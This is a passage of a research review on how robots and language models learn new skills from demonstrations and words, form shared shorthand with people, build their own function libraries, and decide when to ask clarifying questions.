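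Force and contact are hard to describe, even in tasks that seem trivial. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together, which is far easier to show than to explain. The Architects in the LEGO experiment could say "put it here" because the Builders already knew how to do this.

### A battery and its diagram

In the Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis *What needs to be learned in robot learning?*, Doan (2026) examined what instructions leave out, starting with a diagram of how to insert a cylindrical battery.

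Diagrams of a task are sparse and give no exact measurements, but some of the missing information could be calculated. A vision-language model identified the parts and how they touch, and an optimization program then worked out sizes and positions that fitted together, producing an accurate three-dimensional simulation of the task.

Doan then designed the movements for a real robot by hand, using the stages from the diagram as targets. This revealed that the diagram had left out "tricks", which are short movements that the robot runs without checking its sensors, relying on the physical properties of the parts to make them work. The tricks were more robust than simple methods that kept correcting the movement from sensor readings. People use tricks like this too. Someone changing a battery will often push one end against the spring and let the other end drop into place, and may never have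 put this into words.

This is one task, and it used a diagram rather than a spoken explanation. But a written instruction such as "insert the battery, flat end first" would leave out the same information, and its writer might not be able to supply it.

### Asking for a demonstration

A robot can learn a movement it lacks by asking a person to demonstrate it. Gu, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue*, built a sandwich-making arm that did this. A language model turned the user's request into a list of skills, and the system compared the description of each skill with those in its library. If the best match scored at least 0.95, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1, the robot proposed that skill and waited for the user to agree. Otherwise it said it didn't know the skill and asked the user to demonstrate it by steering the arm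 with a hand controller.

The system then trained a small set of extra weights for the new skill and left its other weights unchanged, so that the training couldn't damage old skills. The researchers allowed more than five hours for this training, and participants came back at least a day later.

Sixteen people taught the arm either to pour pepper or to spread butter, with as few as three demonstrations. When they returned and asked for the same sandwich, the new skill worked all 16 times, but the arm completed only 13 sandwiches. The other three presumably failed because of skills the arm had before the study, which failed in 4 of 48 attempts. Programmers had worked out in advance how the arm would pick up and put down its tools. The researchers left out chopping because the arm's collision protection would have stopped it each time the blade hit the board.

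A user who has demonstrated and named a skill can call it again by name. A researcher taught Vocal Sandbox camera movements this way, by guiding the robot's arm. The wording of a request also determines whether the robot asks for help, which is riskier because similar descriptions don't always mean similar movements. "Spread the butter" and "spread the honey" could match closely even though the robot can do only one of them, so it might not ask for help when it needs it. A user who says "grease the bread" might have to demonstrate spreading butter again.

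### Copying a video without retraining

Newer systems can skip the hours of training. In *in-context learning*, the demonstration becomes part of the model's input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey published in September, contrast this with fine-tuning. If $h_t$ is what the robot has observed and done so far and $A_t$ is its next chunk of movements, the two methods are

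$$\text{fine-tuning: } A_t \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{task}}}(\cdot \mid h_t) \qquad \text{in context: } A_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid h_t, D)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's original weights, $\theta_{\text{task}}$ for its weights after fine-tuning, and $D$ for the demonstration.

In *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot performs a task by following a single video of a person doing it. As the robot works, the model estimates how far through the video it has got. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next if the task continues as in the video, and works out movements that would produce those images. The predicted images show a gripper seen by the robot's own cameras instead of a human hand filmed from outside, so the model never has to translate directly from a hand to motor commands.

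The model learned this from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, paired by task, and then from 5,847 videos of people. Chen and colleagues tested it on a two-armed robot with tasks that required skills missing from those recordings. The robot made 20 attempts at each task.

| Model | What it received for the new task | Preparation per task | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model instructed in words | A sentence | None | 17% |
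| Best earlier video method | One human video | One recording | 19% |
| HOST | One human video | 29 seconds | 62% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 50 robot demonstrations | 4 to 5 hours | 56% |

The earlier video method received the same video as HOST but did hardly better than a model that received a sentence, so showing isn't automatically better than telling. Chen and colleagues built their own versions of the earlier methods for this comparison. Fine-tuning also reduced success on old tasks, which the table doesn't show. The strongest fine-tuned model fell to 43% on those tasks, while HOST kept its old skills. The robot can also store the video and reuse it, so a library entry could be a name attached to a recording.

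Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) has the most direct comparison of words and demonstrations. The company trained two versions of a model with the same recordings and the same amount of computing, one to take instructions in words and the other from a video demonstration. With 1,000 hours of recordings, the word model completed 53% of steps on familiar tasks, compared with 43% for the video model. With 100,000 hours, the word model completed 9% of steps on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 66% for the video model. The word model needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the video model's performance after a single demonstration.

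Skild AI gives two reasons for the gap. Some tasks require new movements, such as flipping a pancake, which S1 did after seeing a single video. Others require new sequences of familiar movements, for which there may be no concise instruction. But a person can explain a new sequence one step at a time, so some of the gap probably comes from using short instructions and would shrink with more detailed ones. The company also used its own set of tasks, and people stepped in after failures so that every step could be scored.

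It is hard to tell whether a movement learned this way is new to the robot. Generalist AI prompted its model with demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds and reached 59% success on ten simple tasks. Ten steps of training on five minutes of data raised this to 83% while changing the weights by less than 0.15%. The company says such quick adaptation is closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to ordinary training. Huang and colleagues likewise describe context as a way to direct abilities that a robot already has. On this view, a video and a sentence both direct existing abilities, but the video specifies the movement far more precisely.

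### What a demonstration leaves open

A demonstration contains so much detail that the learner has to guess which parts matter. If a person slowly lifts a mug by its handle with the left hand, the robot could copy the speed, the hand, the grip or only the result. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*, call this *prompt ambiguity*. They chose to have their robot copy the kind of action, the choice of object, the order of steps and the place to grip. It should ignore speed, the hand's appearance, the background and moderate differences in the objects' positions.

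They built this decision into the training recordings, for instance by recording the same object with different grips so that the robot could not predict the grip from the object alone. In tests with a cup, a tape measure and a roll of tape, the robot used the demonstrated grip 82% of the time on average, compared with 49% when each object had always appeared with one grip in training. The order of steps was much easier, and the robot followed it about equally well without special recordings. Predicting the grip from the object is the same kind of shortcut that LIBERO's scenes allowed.

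*Show or Tell?* (2020), an experiment in which people taught either by demonstration or by chat, concludes that demonstrations are robust but unspecific, while language is more precise when it succeeds. It could be easier for a teacher to say which parts of a demonstration matter than to show it, for example with "watch where I hold it, the speed doesn't matter". But a robot may not be able to use such a remark, since the retrained VLAs in the coaching experiments hardly responded to "by the green end".

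Words can also be better than demonstrations for choosing between tasks the robot knows. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on only three ways to fold a sweater. It succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts when they named the fold and in 59 of 75 when they demonstrated it. In some of the failures after a demonstration, the robot folded the sweater well but used the wrong fold. In simulated tests with hundreds of training tasks, demonstrations worked better than words for tasks that were not in the training set. But those tasks combined familiar skills in new ways, and Patel and colleagues say a different test is needed to show whether one demonstration can teach an entirely new movement.

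### Practicing the missing movement

A robot can also try to work out the movement for itself. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) started with 50 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up and placing a bottle. A vision-language model divided them into short labeled movements such as "lift upward", and the researchers trained a VLA on these movements. In all 16 trials, it did one movement on command and then stopped. A VLA trained on the undivided recordings carried on with the rest of the task every time.

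When the robot gets a new task, such as opening a bottle and pouring out its contents, the process runs as follows:

1. The vision-language model writes a plan as a list of primitives and flags any that are missing from the VLA's vocabulary.
2. For each missing primitive, it looks at the scene and chooses one direction or axis of rotation and an amount.
3. The robot attempts the whole task. The VLA does the familiar parts, and a simple controller makes the new movement at a fixed speed.
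4. The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded.
5. The researchers retrain the VLA on its original data plus the new movements from successful attempts.

The robot collected 20 successful twists in 23 attempts, which took about 40 minutes, and 20 successful pours in 31 attempts, which took about 85 minutes. After retraining, it succeeded at twisting 92% of the time and at pouring 96%. CaP-X, a system that had the same vision-language model compose the movements anew each time, succeeded 32% and 16% of the time. The retrained robot could then open the bottle and pour from it, a sequence of 14 primitives, in 80% of attempts without a demonstration of the combined task. CoachSI also trained a robot on its own successes, but that robot could already do most of the individual steps.

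InSight uses language for more than the other methods do. The labels are used to identify which movement is missing, and the new label becomes a command that later plans can use. The first attempt at the movement is based on an axis and an amount, which could be stated in a sentence ("turn the cap a quarter turn to the left"). Twisting and pouring are simple enough to describe that way, but a toss needs several joints to move together at changing speeds, and Wang and colleagues allowed only one axis at a time and one speed. A person also had to reset the scene between attempts.

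### How far words have come by late 2026

Showing a robot a new movement has become much quicker since 2024. The people who taught the sandwich arm had to steer it several times and come back another day. Skild AI's robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after a person started recording its only demonstration.

There has been some progress with words alone, though less. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a model that predicts video and robot movements together from a written instruction. It generalized more than twice as well as leading VLAs to verbs and motions that were missing from its training. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, without motor commands, improved its results on unseen tasks by over 42%. Both gains are relative, so the success rates may still be low. A model like this could learn what whisking looks like without ever having whisked,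 and the word would then refer to something the robot can try to reproduce.

To show that words alone can teach a robot a movement, researchers would need one that depends on force or timing and appears in neither the robot's recordings nor any video the model was trained on. Its absence is hard to check, as Physical Intelligence found when it searched its data for air fryers. A teacher would describe the movement under an invented name, and the robot would have to perform it with several objects, without a demonstration or practice. The robot should fail when given only the name, or a description with the directions and timing reversed, because success would mean it had already learned the movement.

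## Can language models form useful abstractions and shorthand themselves?

In Voxelurn and Vocal Sandbox, a person decided which steps to name and what to call them. To do this itself, a language model would need two abilities. The first is finding useful abstractions, as a cook does when they notice that several sauces begin with butter and flour. The second is settling on shorthand that others understand, as cooks do when they call that base a "roux". Researchers test these abilities separately. A model could write a useful library of functions and still describe each one to its user at full length.

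### Looking for repetition in programs

Earlier systems looked for abstractions in programs that already worked. DreamCoder (2021), the source of McCarthy and colleagues' library-learning method, keeps new commands that shorten the programs by more than they lengthen the library. LILO (2024) added a language model to search for programs and document the new commands. Its developers also tried having the language model propose the commands, but this did not work. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs, saves the programs that succeed when it runs them.

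Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, point out that these systems find recurring patterns in code, while a person giving instructions packs many actions into a phrase. The patterns may not match the phrases people use. For example, McCarthy and colleagues' model kept finding commands for parts of towers, which people hardly ever mentioned. Lisha and Tsarfaty looked for abstractions in the instructions themselves.

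### Drawing a flower on a hexagonal board

Their main test is HEXAGONS, a 2022 dataset from a drawing game. One player described a picture on a board of 180 hexagonal tiles, and another tried to copy it onto an empty board. The game rewarded speed as well as accuracy, so players said things like "a blue flower" for a tile and the six around it. The dataset has 4,177 instructions for 620 pictures, with ratings of how abstract the instructions are.

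Lisha and Tsarfaty gave language models all the instructions for a picture at once and compared three ways of answering:

- a list of tiles to paint, each with a row, a column and a color
- an ordinary Python program that produces this list
- a Python program that can also call HexaGen, a DSL of 41 operations that they wrote for the task

With HexaGen, a blue flower takes three lines:

```
center = Tile(5, 9)
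flower = center + center.neighbors("all")
flower.draw("blue")
```

Without it, the program has to work out where the six neighbors are. The columns of a hexagonal board are staggered, so their positions depend on whether the column number is odd or even.

The main score, F1, is twice the number of correctly painted tiles, divided by the number the model painted plus the number it should have painted. If a model paints six of a flower's seven tiles and two wrong ones, its F1 is $12/(8+7) = 0.8$.

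| Model | List of tiles | Plain Python | Python with HexaGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (High) | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.556 | 0.587 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.512 |

"High" means that the model did more reasoning before answering. The two strongest models matched the human players' score of 0.821 when they used HexaGen, but they still made many mistakes. GPT-5.1 got the whole board right for 44% of pictures with HexaGen, compared with 32% when it listed the tiles and 30% with plain Python.

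The library made no difference for the most explicit instructions, but it raised F1 by as much as 0.21 for the more abstract ones. This is good evidence that HexaGen helps by supplying concepts such as "neighbors" and "rotate", since a library that only made programs tidier should have helped with explicit instructions too.

Lisha and Tsarfaty also wrote a library of eight operations for designing three-dimensional objects. A vision-language model compared designs from programs that used the library with designs from programs that didn't, and preferred those made with the library in seven of eight comparisons. This was partly because fewer of the programs that used the library crashed.

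### When the model writes the library

The researchers then had each model write its own library, starting from little more than a command to paint one tile. The model read the training instructions alongside the finished boards and proposed operations that seemed to recur. It wrote code and a small worked example for each operation, then documented the whole library. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the instructions, and each model wrote three libraries for each.

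| Model | Basic commands only | Own library (best average of the three ways) | HexaGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.542 | 0.565 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.512 |

No model's own libraries matched HexaGen on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with no library. The table also favors the models, because it reports the best of the three ways, chosen after the results were known.

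The libraries GPT-5.1 wrote varied a lot in quality. One reached an F1 of 0.816 and got 45.2% of boards completely right, slightly above the 44.1% average with HexaGen. Another, written under the same conditions, reached an F1 of only 0.700. GPT-5.1 can evidently write a good library for this task, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Lisha and Tsarfaty inspected these two libraries and found that they covered roughly the same operations. The better one had the geometry right but had no way to combine shapes or find which tiles lie inside a shape. The worse one treated the board as rectangular. Seven of its ten operations depended on this assumption, and all seven painted the wrong tiles without raising an error.

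As a safeguard, the system deleted any operation that crashed or failed its own worked example. But GPT-5.1 had also written the examples. If it treated the board as rectangular, it would have made the same mistake in the code and in the expected answer, so the two would have matched.

No model had the chance to draw with its library and then revise it. Lisha and Tsarfaty think that running the library once would have exposed the rectangular board. The models are also no longer the newest, and the need for a library may be shrinking. HexaGen raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 by only 0.022 over the basic commands, although it raised the share of perfect boards from 48% to 59%.

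A similar problem appears in ordinary computer work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of written advice, sometimes with scripts, for jobs such as scientific analysis and office work. Skills written by people raised the success rates of three agents by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own skills before starting the tasks, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes the advice was wrong but written with confidence.

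*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a better result for an agent that also evaluates and manages its skills. The skills the agent wrote for itself helped, but less than skills written by people.

### Agents that run what they write

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a team of language-model agents build a robot's library of functions through play, before anyone gave the robot a task. The agents invent a task, write a program for it, run it and check each step. If a step fails, they diagnose the fault and try again. Once the program succeeds, they save its reusable parts as functions with descriptions. Each new function starts as "experimental" and becomes "verified" after repeated success. If it fails repeatedly, it is hidden from later plans.

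To avoid wasting time on tasks that are trivial or hopeless, the agents choose the task with the highest score, where

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times 4r(1-r)$$

Here $r$ is the average success rate so far of the skills the task needs. The second factor is 1 when $r$ is 0.5, and 0 when the skills always work or never do. Novelty is 1 for a skill the robot has never tried on a given object, and falls to 1/3 after eight tries. A skill that works 90% of the time therefore scores 0.36 on an object the robot has never tried it on, about the same as the 0.33 for a skill that works half the time and that the robot has tried on the object eight times.

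On LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, the full system succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, another agent that writes robot programs. That comparison includes the system's planning and checking as well as its library. When Zhang and colleagues gave CaP-Agent0 only the library, its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points in a different simulator and by 8.8 points on real robots. Self-written functions that have passed testing therefore seem to help even when another agent uses them.

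Running the code helps only if the model can work out what went wrong. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), newer models wrote programs for five difficult simulated tasks, such as plugging in a USB-C connector, and revised them twice after receiving feedback on how the programs performed. Claude Opus 5, at its "high" setting, improved from 41% success to 81%, about the same as a program written by people (82%). GPT-6 Astra received the same kind of feedback but improved only from 43% to 48%.

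The models that improved most had also written more new code in their first programs. New code made up 24% of the lines for Opus 5 at its highest setting, but only 4% to 7% for Astra and three other models that improved little. Those four models mostly reused the skills the researchers supplied. Because every model started with expert skills for each task, the study tests whether models can repair and extend a library, but not whether they can create one from nothing.

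Dividing a program into named skills also made failures easier to trace. In a task where the robot had to hang up a wrench, Opus 5 kept changing the final reach when it got feedback only on the whole attempt, and the robot succeeded 7% of the time. The mistake was made earlier, in judging where the wrench's ring was. Feedback on each skill's outcome revealed this error, and success rose to 90%. Across the five tasks, success averaged 52% with feedback on each skill and 25% with feedback on the whole attempt, though packing syringes went better with feedback on the whole attempt.

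Other systems test skills as part of maintaining the library. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), an agent in the system RAX practices each skill on the robot before adding it to the library. The agent also writes checks for whether the skill can start and whether it has finished. In *RoboEvo²* (2026), GPT-6 Astra revises a library of robot skills after recorded failures. The system keeps earlier versions of each skill, which should make it easier to undo a revision that stops the skill from working where it used to.

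These agents choose units that help them complete tasks, but nothing in the process favors units that a person would ask for. A robot might save a function for approaching a handle at a certain angle, which is useful to the robot but of no interest to its user. For the library to help the robot and its user talk to each other, they also need to agree on names.

### From a long description to "back meds"

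*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient who asks a nurse for a particular medicine. The first time, the patient has to describe the bottle, its label and the room it is in, but after a week, "back meds" is enough.

Psychologists study this with picture-describing experiments called *repeated reference games*. The pictures are often similar, such as four photographs of cats. Each one comes up several times, and after every turn both the speaker and the listener find out whether the listener chose correctly. People shorten a description mostly by dropping words from the previous version.

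Hawkins and colleagues built a neural network that adjusts to its partner as they play. They describe its task with the formula

$$P(\theta_i \mid D_i, \Theta) \propto P(D_i \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i \mid \Theta)$$

where $\theta_i$ is how partner $i$ uses words, $D_i$ is what that partner has said so far, and $\Theta$ is how people in general use words. The first factor on the right favors explanations that fit what the partner has said. The second keeps the estimate close to ordinary usage, so that one odd name doesn't disturb everything else the network knows.

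The researchers updated the network's weights slightly after every turn. If a description such as "two men are sitting on a bench" had worked, they also trained the network on "two men" and "a bench", so that it could connect a later, shorter name to the long description. When the network played the listener with human speakers, the pairs became more accurate and efficient as it adapted.

### Models that don't get shorter

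A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but its context includes the earlier exchanges. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether this context was enough for models to form shorthand, using five models that accept images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

None of the five models became more efficient as a speaker unless told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while the two weaker models mostly repeated themselves. The three stronger models did shorten their messages each time when instructed to, but they kept using new words for the same picture. A listener who has just learned "the sleepy cat" gains little from that if the next message is "the gray one".

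The three models behaved much like people only after Hua and Artzi told them to shorten their messages, reuse words from earlier ones, and stick with a message once it couldn't get any shorter. These instructions almost fully describe the behavior the researchers were testing for, and they apply only to this game.

Training models to use shorthand works better than instructing them to. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. They trained two small models to prefer the short version for a repeated mention and the full version for a first one. Training on the full version matters because a model that has only learned to be brief might say "back meds" to a nurse on the first day.

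The models played a game with words in place of pictures, in which the speaker had to describe an everyday object without naming it. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Llama's by 14%. Human speakers' messages ended at 17.3 characters. The training hardly affected the models' general abilities.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models practice a picture-guessing game with each other. The speaker wrote four descriptions of a picture, a second model guessed the picture from each one, and training favored the shortest description that led to a correct guess. When the trained speaker played with human listeners, its messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while listeners chose correctly more often. Its messages about tangrams, which are abstract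 figures made from simple shapes, became 29% shorter.

Training on success alone made messages about 7% longer over the game, while training on length alone made them short but hard to understand. So language models can learn to shorten their descriptions, but training that rewards only success does not encourage this.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested a stronger model, GPT-5, without special training. GPT-5 and students played 50 rounds, five for each of ten tangram figures, taking turns as speaker. The students didn't know whether their partner was a person.

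| Pair | Correct choices, early to late | Words per description, early to late | Described by analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 24% |

People said things like "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed triangles and their positions. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name, but GPT-5 went back to its own long description on its turn.

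GPT-5's style accounted for only part of the problem. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. Two copies of GPT-5 with these instructions reached high accuracy with short names. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 wrote messages about as short as people's and were slightly more accurate than before, but they still did much worse than two people. The researchers suggest that two people, or two copies of GPT-5, start with similar interpretations of a figure, while a person and GPT-5 do not.

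This may help explain why Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker did better with people on tangrams. Before the simulated games, they had trained the model's image-processing component on people's descriptions of such figures. The model's task was also easier because it was always the speaker and never had to interpret a name a person had made up.

It is less clear whether two copies of GPT-5 form conventions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs on a board of 20 tangram pieces. GPT-5's descriptions stayed at about 90% of their original length, while people's fell to about 30%.

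The researchers then made artificial pairs by matching one speaker's words with those of someone from a different pair describing the same figure. Real human partners shared far more vocabulary than artificial ones, because each pair had its own names for the figures. GPT-5 showed no difference, with about 98% of turns containing shared words whether or not the two agents had played together.

That measure can't show much about GPT-5, because its turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two turns that long will have a word in common. It also doesn't explain Jones and colleagues' result. If copies of GPT-5 succeeded only because they already described things the same way, they should have done well from the start, but they began at 56%. They had apparently learned something from each other, though not how to say it briefly. Wang and colleagues' games were also short,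 because a game ended as soon as an agent gave away the answer. Each figure came up less than twice on average, but people in the same task had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention.

### Understanding a name and proposing one

In these experiments, language models were worse at proposing shorthand than at understanding it. Hua and Artzi's 2024 study tested both skills. GPT-4 didn't shorten its own messages unless told to, but it benefited somewhat from the shared history when it was the listener.

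In recorded games between people, the players' messages became shorter as each game went on. When GPT-4 received each message alone, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, because the names the players had settled on were harder to understand without the earlier messages. With the whole history in its context, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.2%, about seven percentage points above its last-round accuracy without the history.

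Human listeners reached 99.5%, so GPT-4 wasn't especially good at this either. It reached 100% in an easier version that showed the pictures only once and gave each one a fixed letter, but it could have done that by matching each new message to an earlier one with similar words, without looking at the pictures.

The evidence on how well GPT-5 understands people's descriptions is incomplete. Mixed pairs did badly, but Jones and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for rounds when the person spoke and rounds when GPT-5 did. The errors could come from people struggling with GPT-5's descriptions of triangles, from GPT-5 failing to find "the ice skater", or from both.

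Users will probably propose most of the names a household robot needs, so whether the robot understands and adopts those names may matter more than the fact that it rarely proposes its own. A user who has taught a robot "pack" would find it tiresome if the robot still asked each time whether to pick up the candy, move it above the bag and let go.

These games test names for pictures, not procedures. The listener chooses from 4 to 20 pictures, all in view, and soon finds out which was right. A robot told to "do the mugs the way we did on Sunday" has no such set to choose from.

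## When should an agent ask, and how does it find out that it misunderstood?

Teaching a robot a name for a task saves effort because one word can then set off many actions, but misunderstanding that word can spoil all of them. Someone who says "pick up the candy" can stop the robot when it reaches for the wrong thing. If they say "pack the party bags" instead, they may be busy with something else while the robot works, and it could fill a dozen bags wrongly before anyone looks.

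A wrong generalization can stay hidden even longer. Flipper went from picking up two blue items to picking up every blue item. If that was wrong, the user would find out only after the robot picked up the third blue item in a room with three, perhaps weeks later.

As a rough rule, a robot should ask a question when doing so saves the user time on average. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds of the user's time and always settles the matter, while candy in the wrong bag takes 30 seconds to fix. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above one in six. If the robot packs twelve bags based on the same word, misunderstanding it takes 360 seconds to fix, and the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 72. To use this rule, the robot needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

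### Keeping every option above a threshold

Models are poor at estimating this unaided. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used past cases to correct for such overconfidence:

1. People collect example situations and label the right next step in each.
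2. For each situation, a language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives every option a probability.
3. The system sets a threshold low enough that most of the right options are above it.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

To find the threshold, sort the probabilities that the model gave to the right options from highest to lowest. With $N$ past cases and an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th probability on the list, where

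$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

Suppose that in nine past cases the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a failure rate of 20%, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.30. The user now says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the user says "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot acts. For a failure rate of 10%, the threshold drops to 0.10, and the robot asks about the second request too.

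The method guarantees that the right option remains at least 80% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and that option misses the threshold only in the last two. The guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are, but a worse model makes the robot ask more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the options labeled D and E, whatever they contained. With GPT-3.5, the robot still met the target in a kitchen task, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

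The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones, so it doesn't cover a taught command that uses a word the user has just made up. Labeling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues between 1.5 and 4 hours, which is too long to repeat for each new word. The guarantee also requires that the user answers correctly, that the robot has an accurate description of the scene, and that it can carry out the step it chooses.

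On a real arm that sorted toy food, the method reached 74% success against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when the robot never asked. But the robot asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

### An unclear request or a missing movement

Asking a question doesn't help if the robot can't make the requested movement. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore applies the threshold to movements the robot can produce. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, a second network predicts what the cameras would see after each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The system then compares the descriptions with the request and adds "none of the above" as an option.

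If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. For example, when a user asks it to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole", it asks whether the user is left-handed. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on the correction.

In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. A spoken question counted as only one step. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it often rated nearly everything as ambiguous, and the robot would have asked almost every time.

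A robot can answer some questions without asking a person. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot looks at the scene from new positions, so that any question it does ask is based on better evidence.

### Either side can start the conversation

In these systems the user gives an instruction and then waits for questions. *Mixed-initiative dialogue* lets either partner make, accept or refuse a proposal. MICoBot, from Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, uses it to decide who does each step of a household task. Before each step it compares two costs:

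$$\text{robot: } T_R \qquad\qquad \text{person: } \frac{\alpha}{p}\, T_H$$

$T_R$ and $T_H$ are the expected times for the robot and the person, including time the robot would lose by failing. The factor $\alpha$ gives extra weight to human effort, and $p$ is the chance that the person agrees to help, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far. As an invented example, suppose $\alpha$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.5. Fetching a bowl takes the person 10 seconds, which counts as 3 × 10 / 0.5 = 60 seconds, so a robot that could do it in 50 seconds doesn't ask. Cutting open a package takes the person 20 seconds, which counts as 120. A robot that can't use scissors would waste its full time limit, perhaps 300 seconds, so it asks for help.

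Eighteen people worked with a real robot in a mock apartment, six on each of three tasks. Each person used both MICoBot and an ordinary language model that assigned the steps. MICoBot finished the whole task in 78% of trials, compared with 28% for the ordinary model. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the ordinary model.

Much of the gain probably came from MICoBot's estimates of how well each of the robot's skills worked. The plain model had only a list of the skills, and it kept assigning steps that the robot couldn't do. Better evidence for two-way conversation comes from simulation, where success fell if only one side could start a discussion, and fell most if the robot couldn't ask for help.

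MICoBot's conversations covered only who would do which step of a fixed plan. While packing a gift box, one participant wanted the tissue paper to lie flatter and offered to fix it if the robot held the toy car. The robot replied that it couldn't put the lid on. The participant asked again to fix the paper first, and the robot said it couldn't wrap the ribbons. The participant then agreed to leave the paper for later.

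### Thirty-seven questions about a cocktail

Dialogue can also produce the plan itself. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an instruction such as "Make a cocktail" into a draft *behavior tree*, a plan whose branches contain actions, checks, repetitions and retries. It then looks for gaps in the draft and asks about them.

The model asked an average of 37 questions per tree. Three other language-model agents, with information about the robot, bartending and everyday life, answered about ten of them and left the rest to the user. The agents were instructed not to answer any question they weren't sure about, because a guess about the user's taste would override the user's choice without the user knowing. On a smaller smoothie task, the three questions that reached the user were exactly the ones about preferences.

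Suzuki and colleagues argue that the agents' answers did no harm, because the resulting trees differed from the user-answered trees about as much as the user-answered trees differed from each other. But that difference was large, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 means identical, so a bad answer could easily go undetected in this comparison.

The smoothie robot tried each action up to three times. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of three succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. The robot's best policy got a strawberry into the blender in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives 66% with retries. Suzuki and colleagues estimate a 34% chance of completing the whole recipe with two strawberries, and 6% if the user asks for six. Because the tree lists every step, a robot could calculate this chance before starting and warn the user.

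After each action, a vision-language model compares images from before and after to judge whether the action worked. If the model wrongly reports a failure, the robot wastes a few attempts, but if it wrongly reports success, the robot carries on without the strawberry and nothing in the plan limits the damage.

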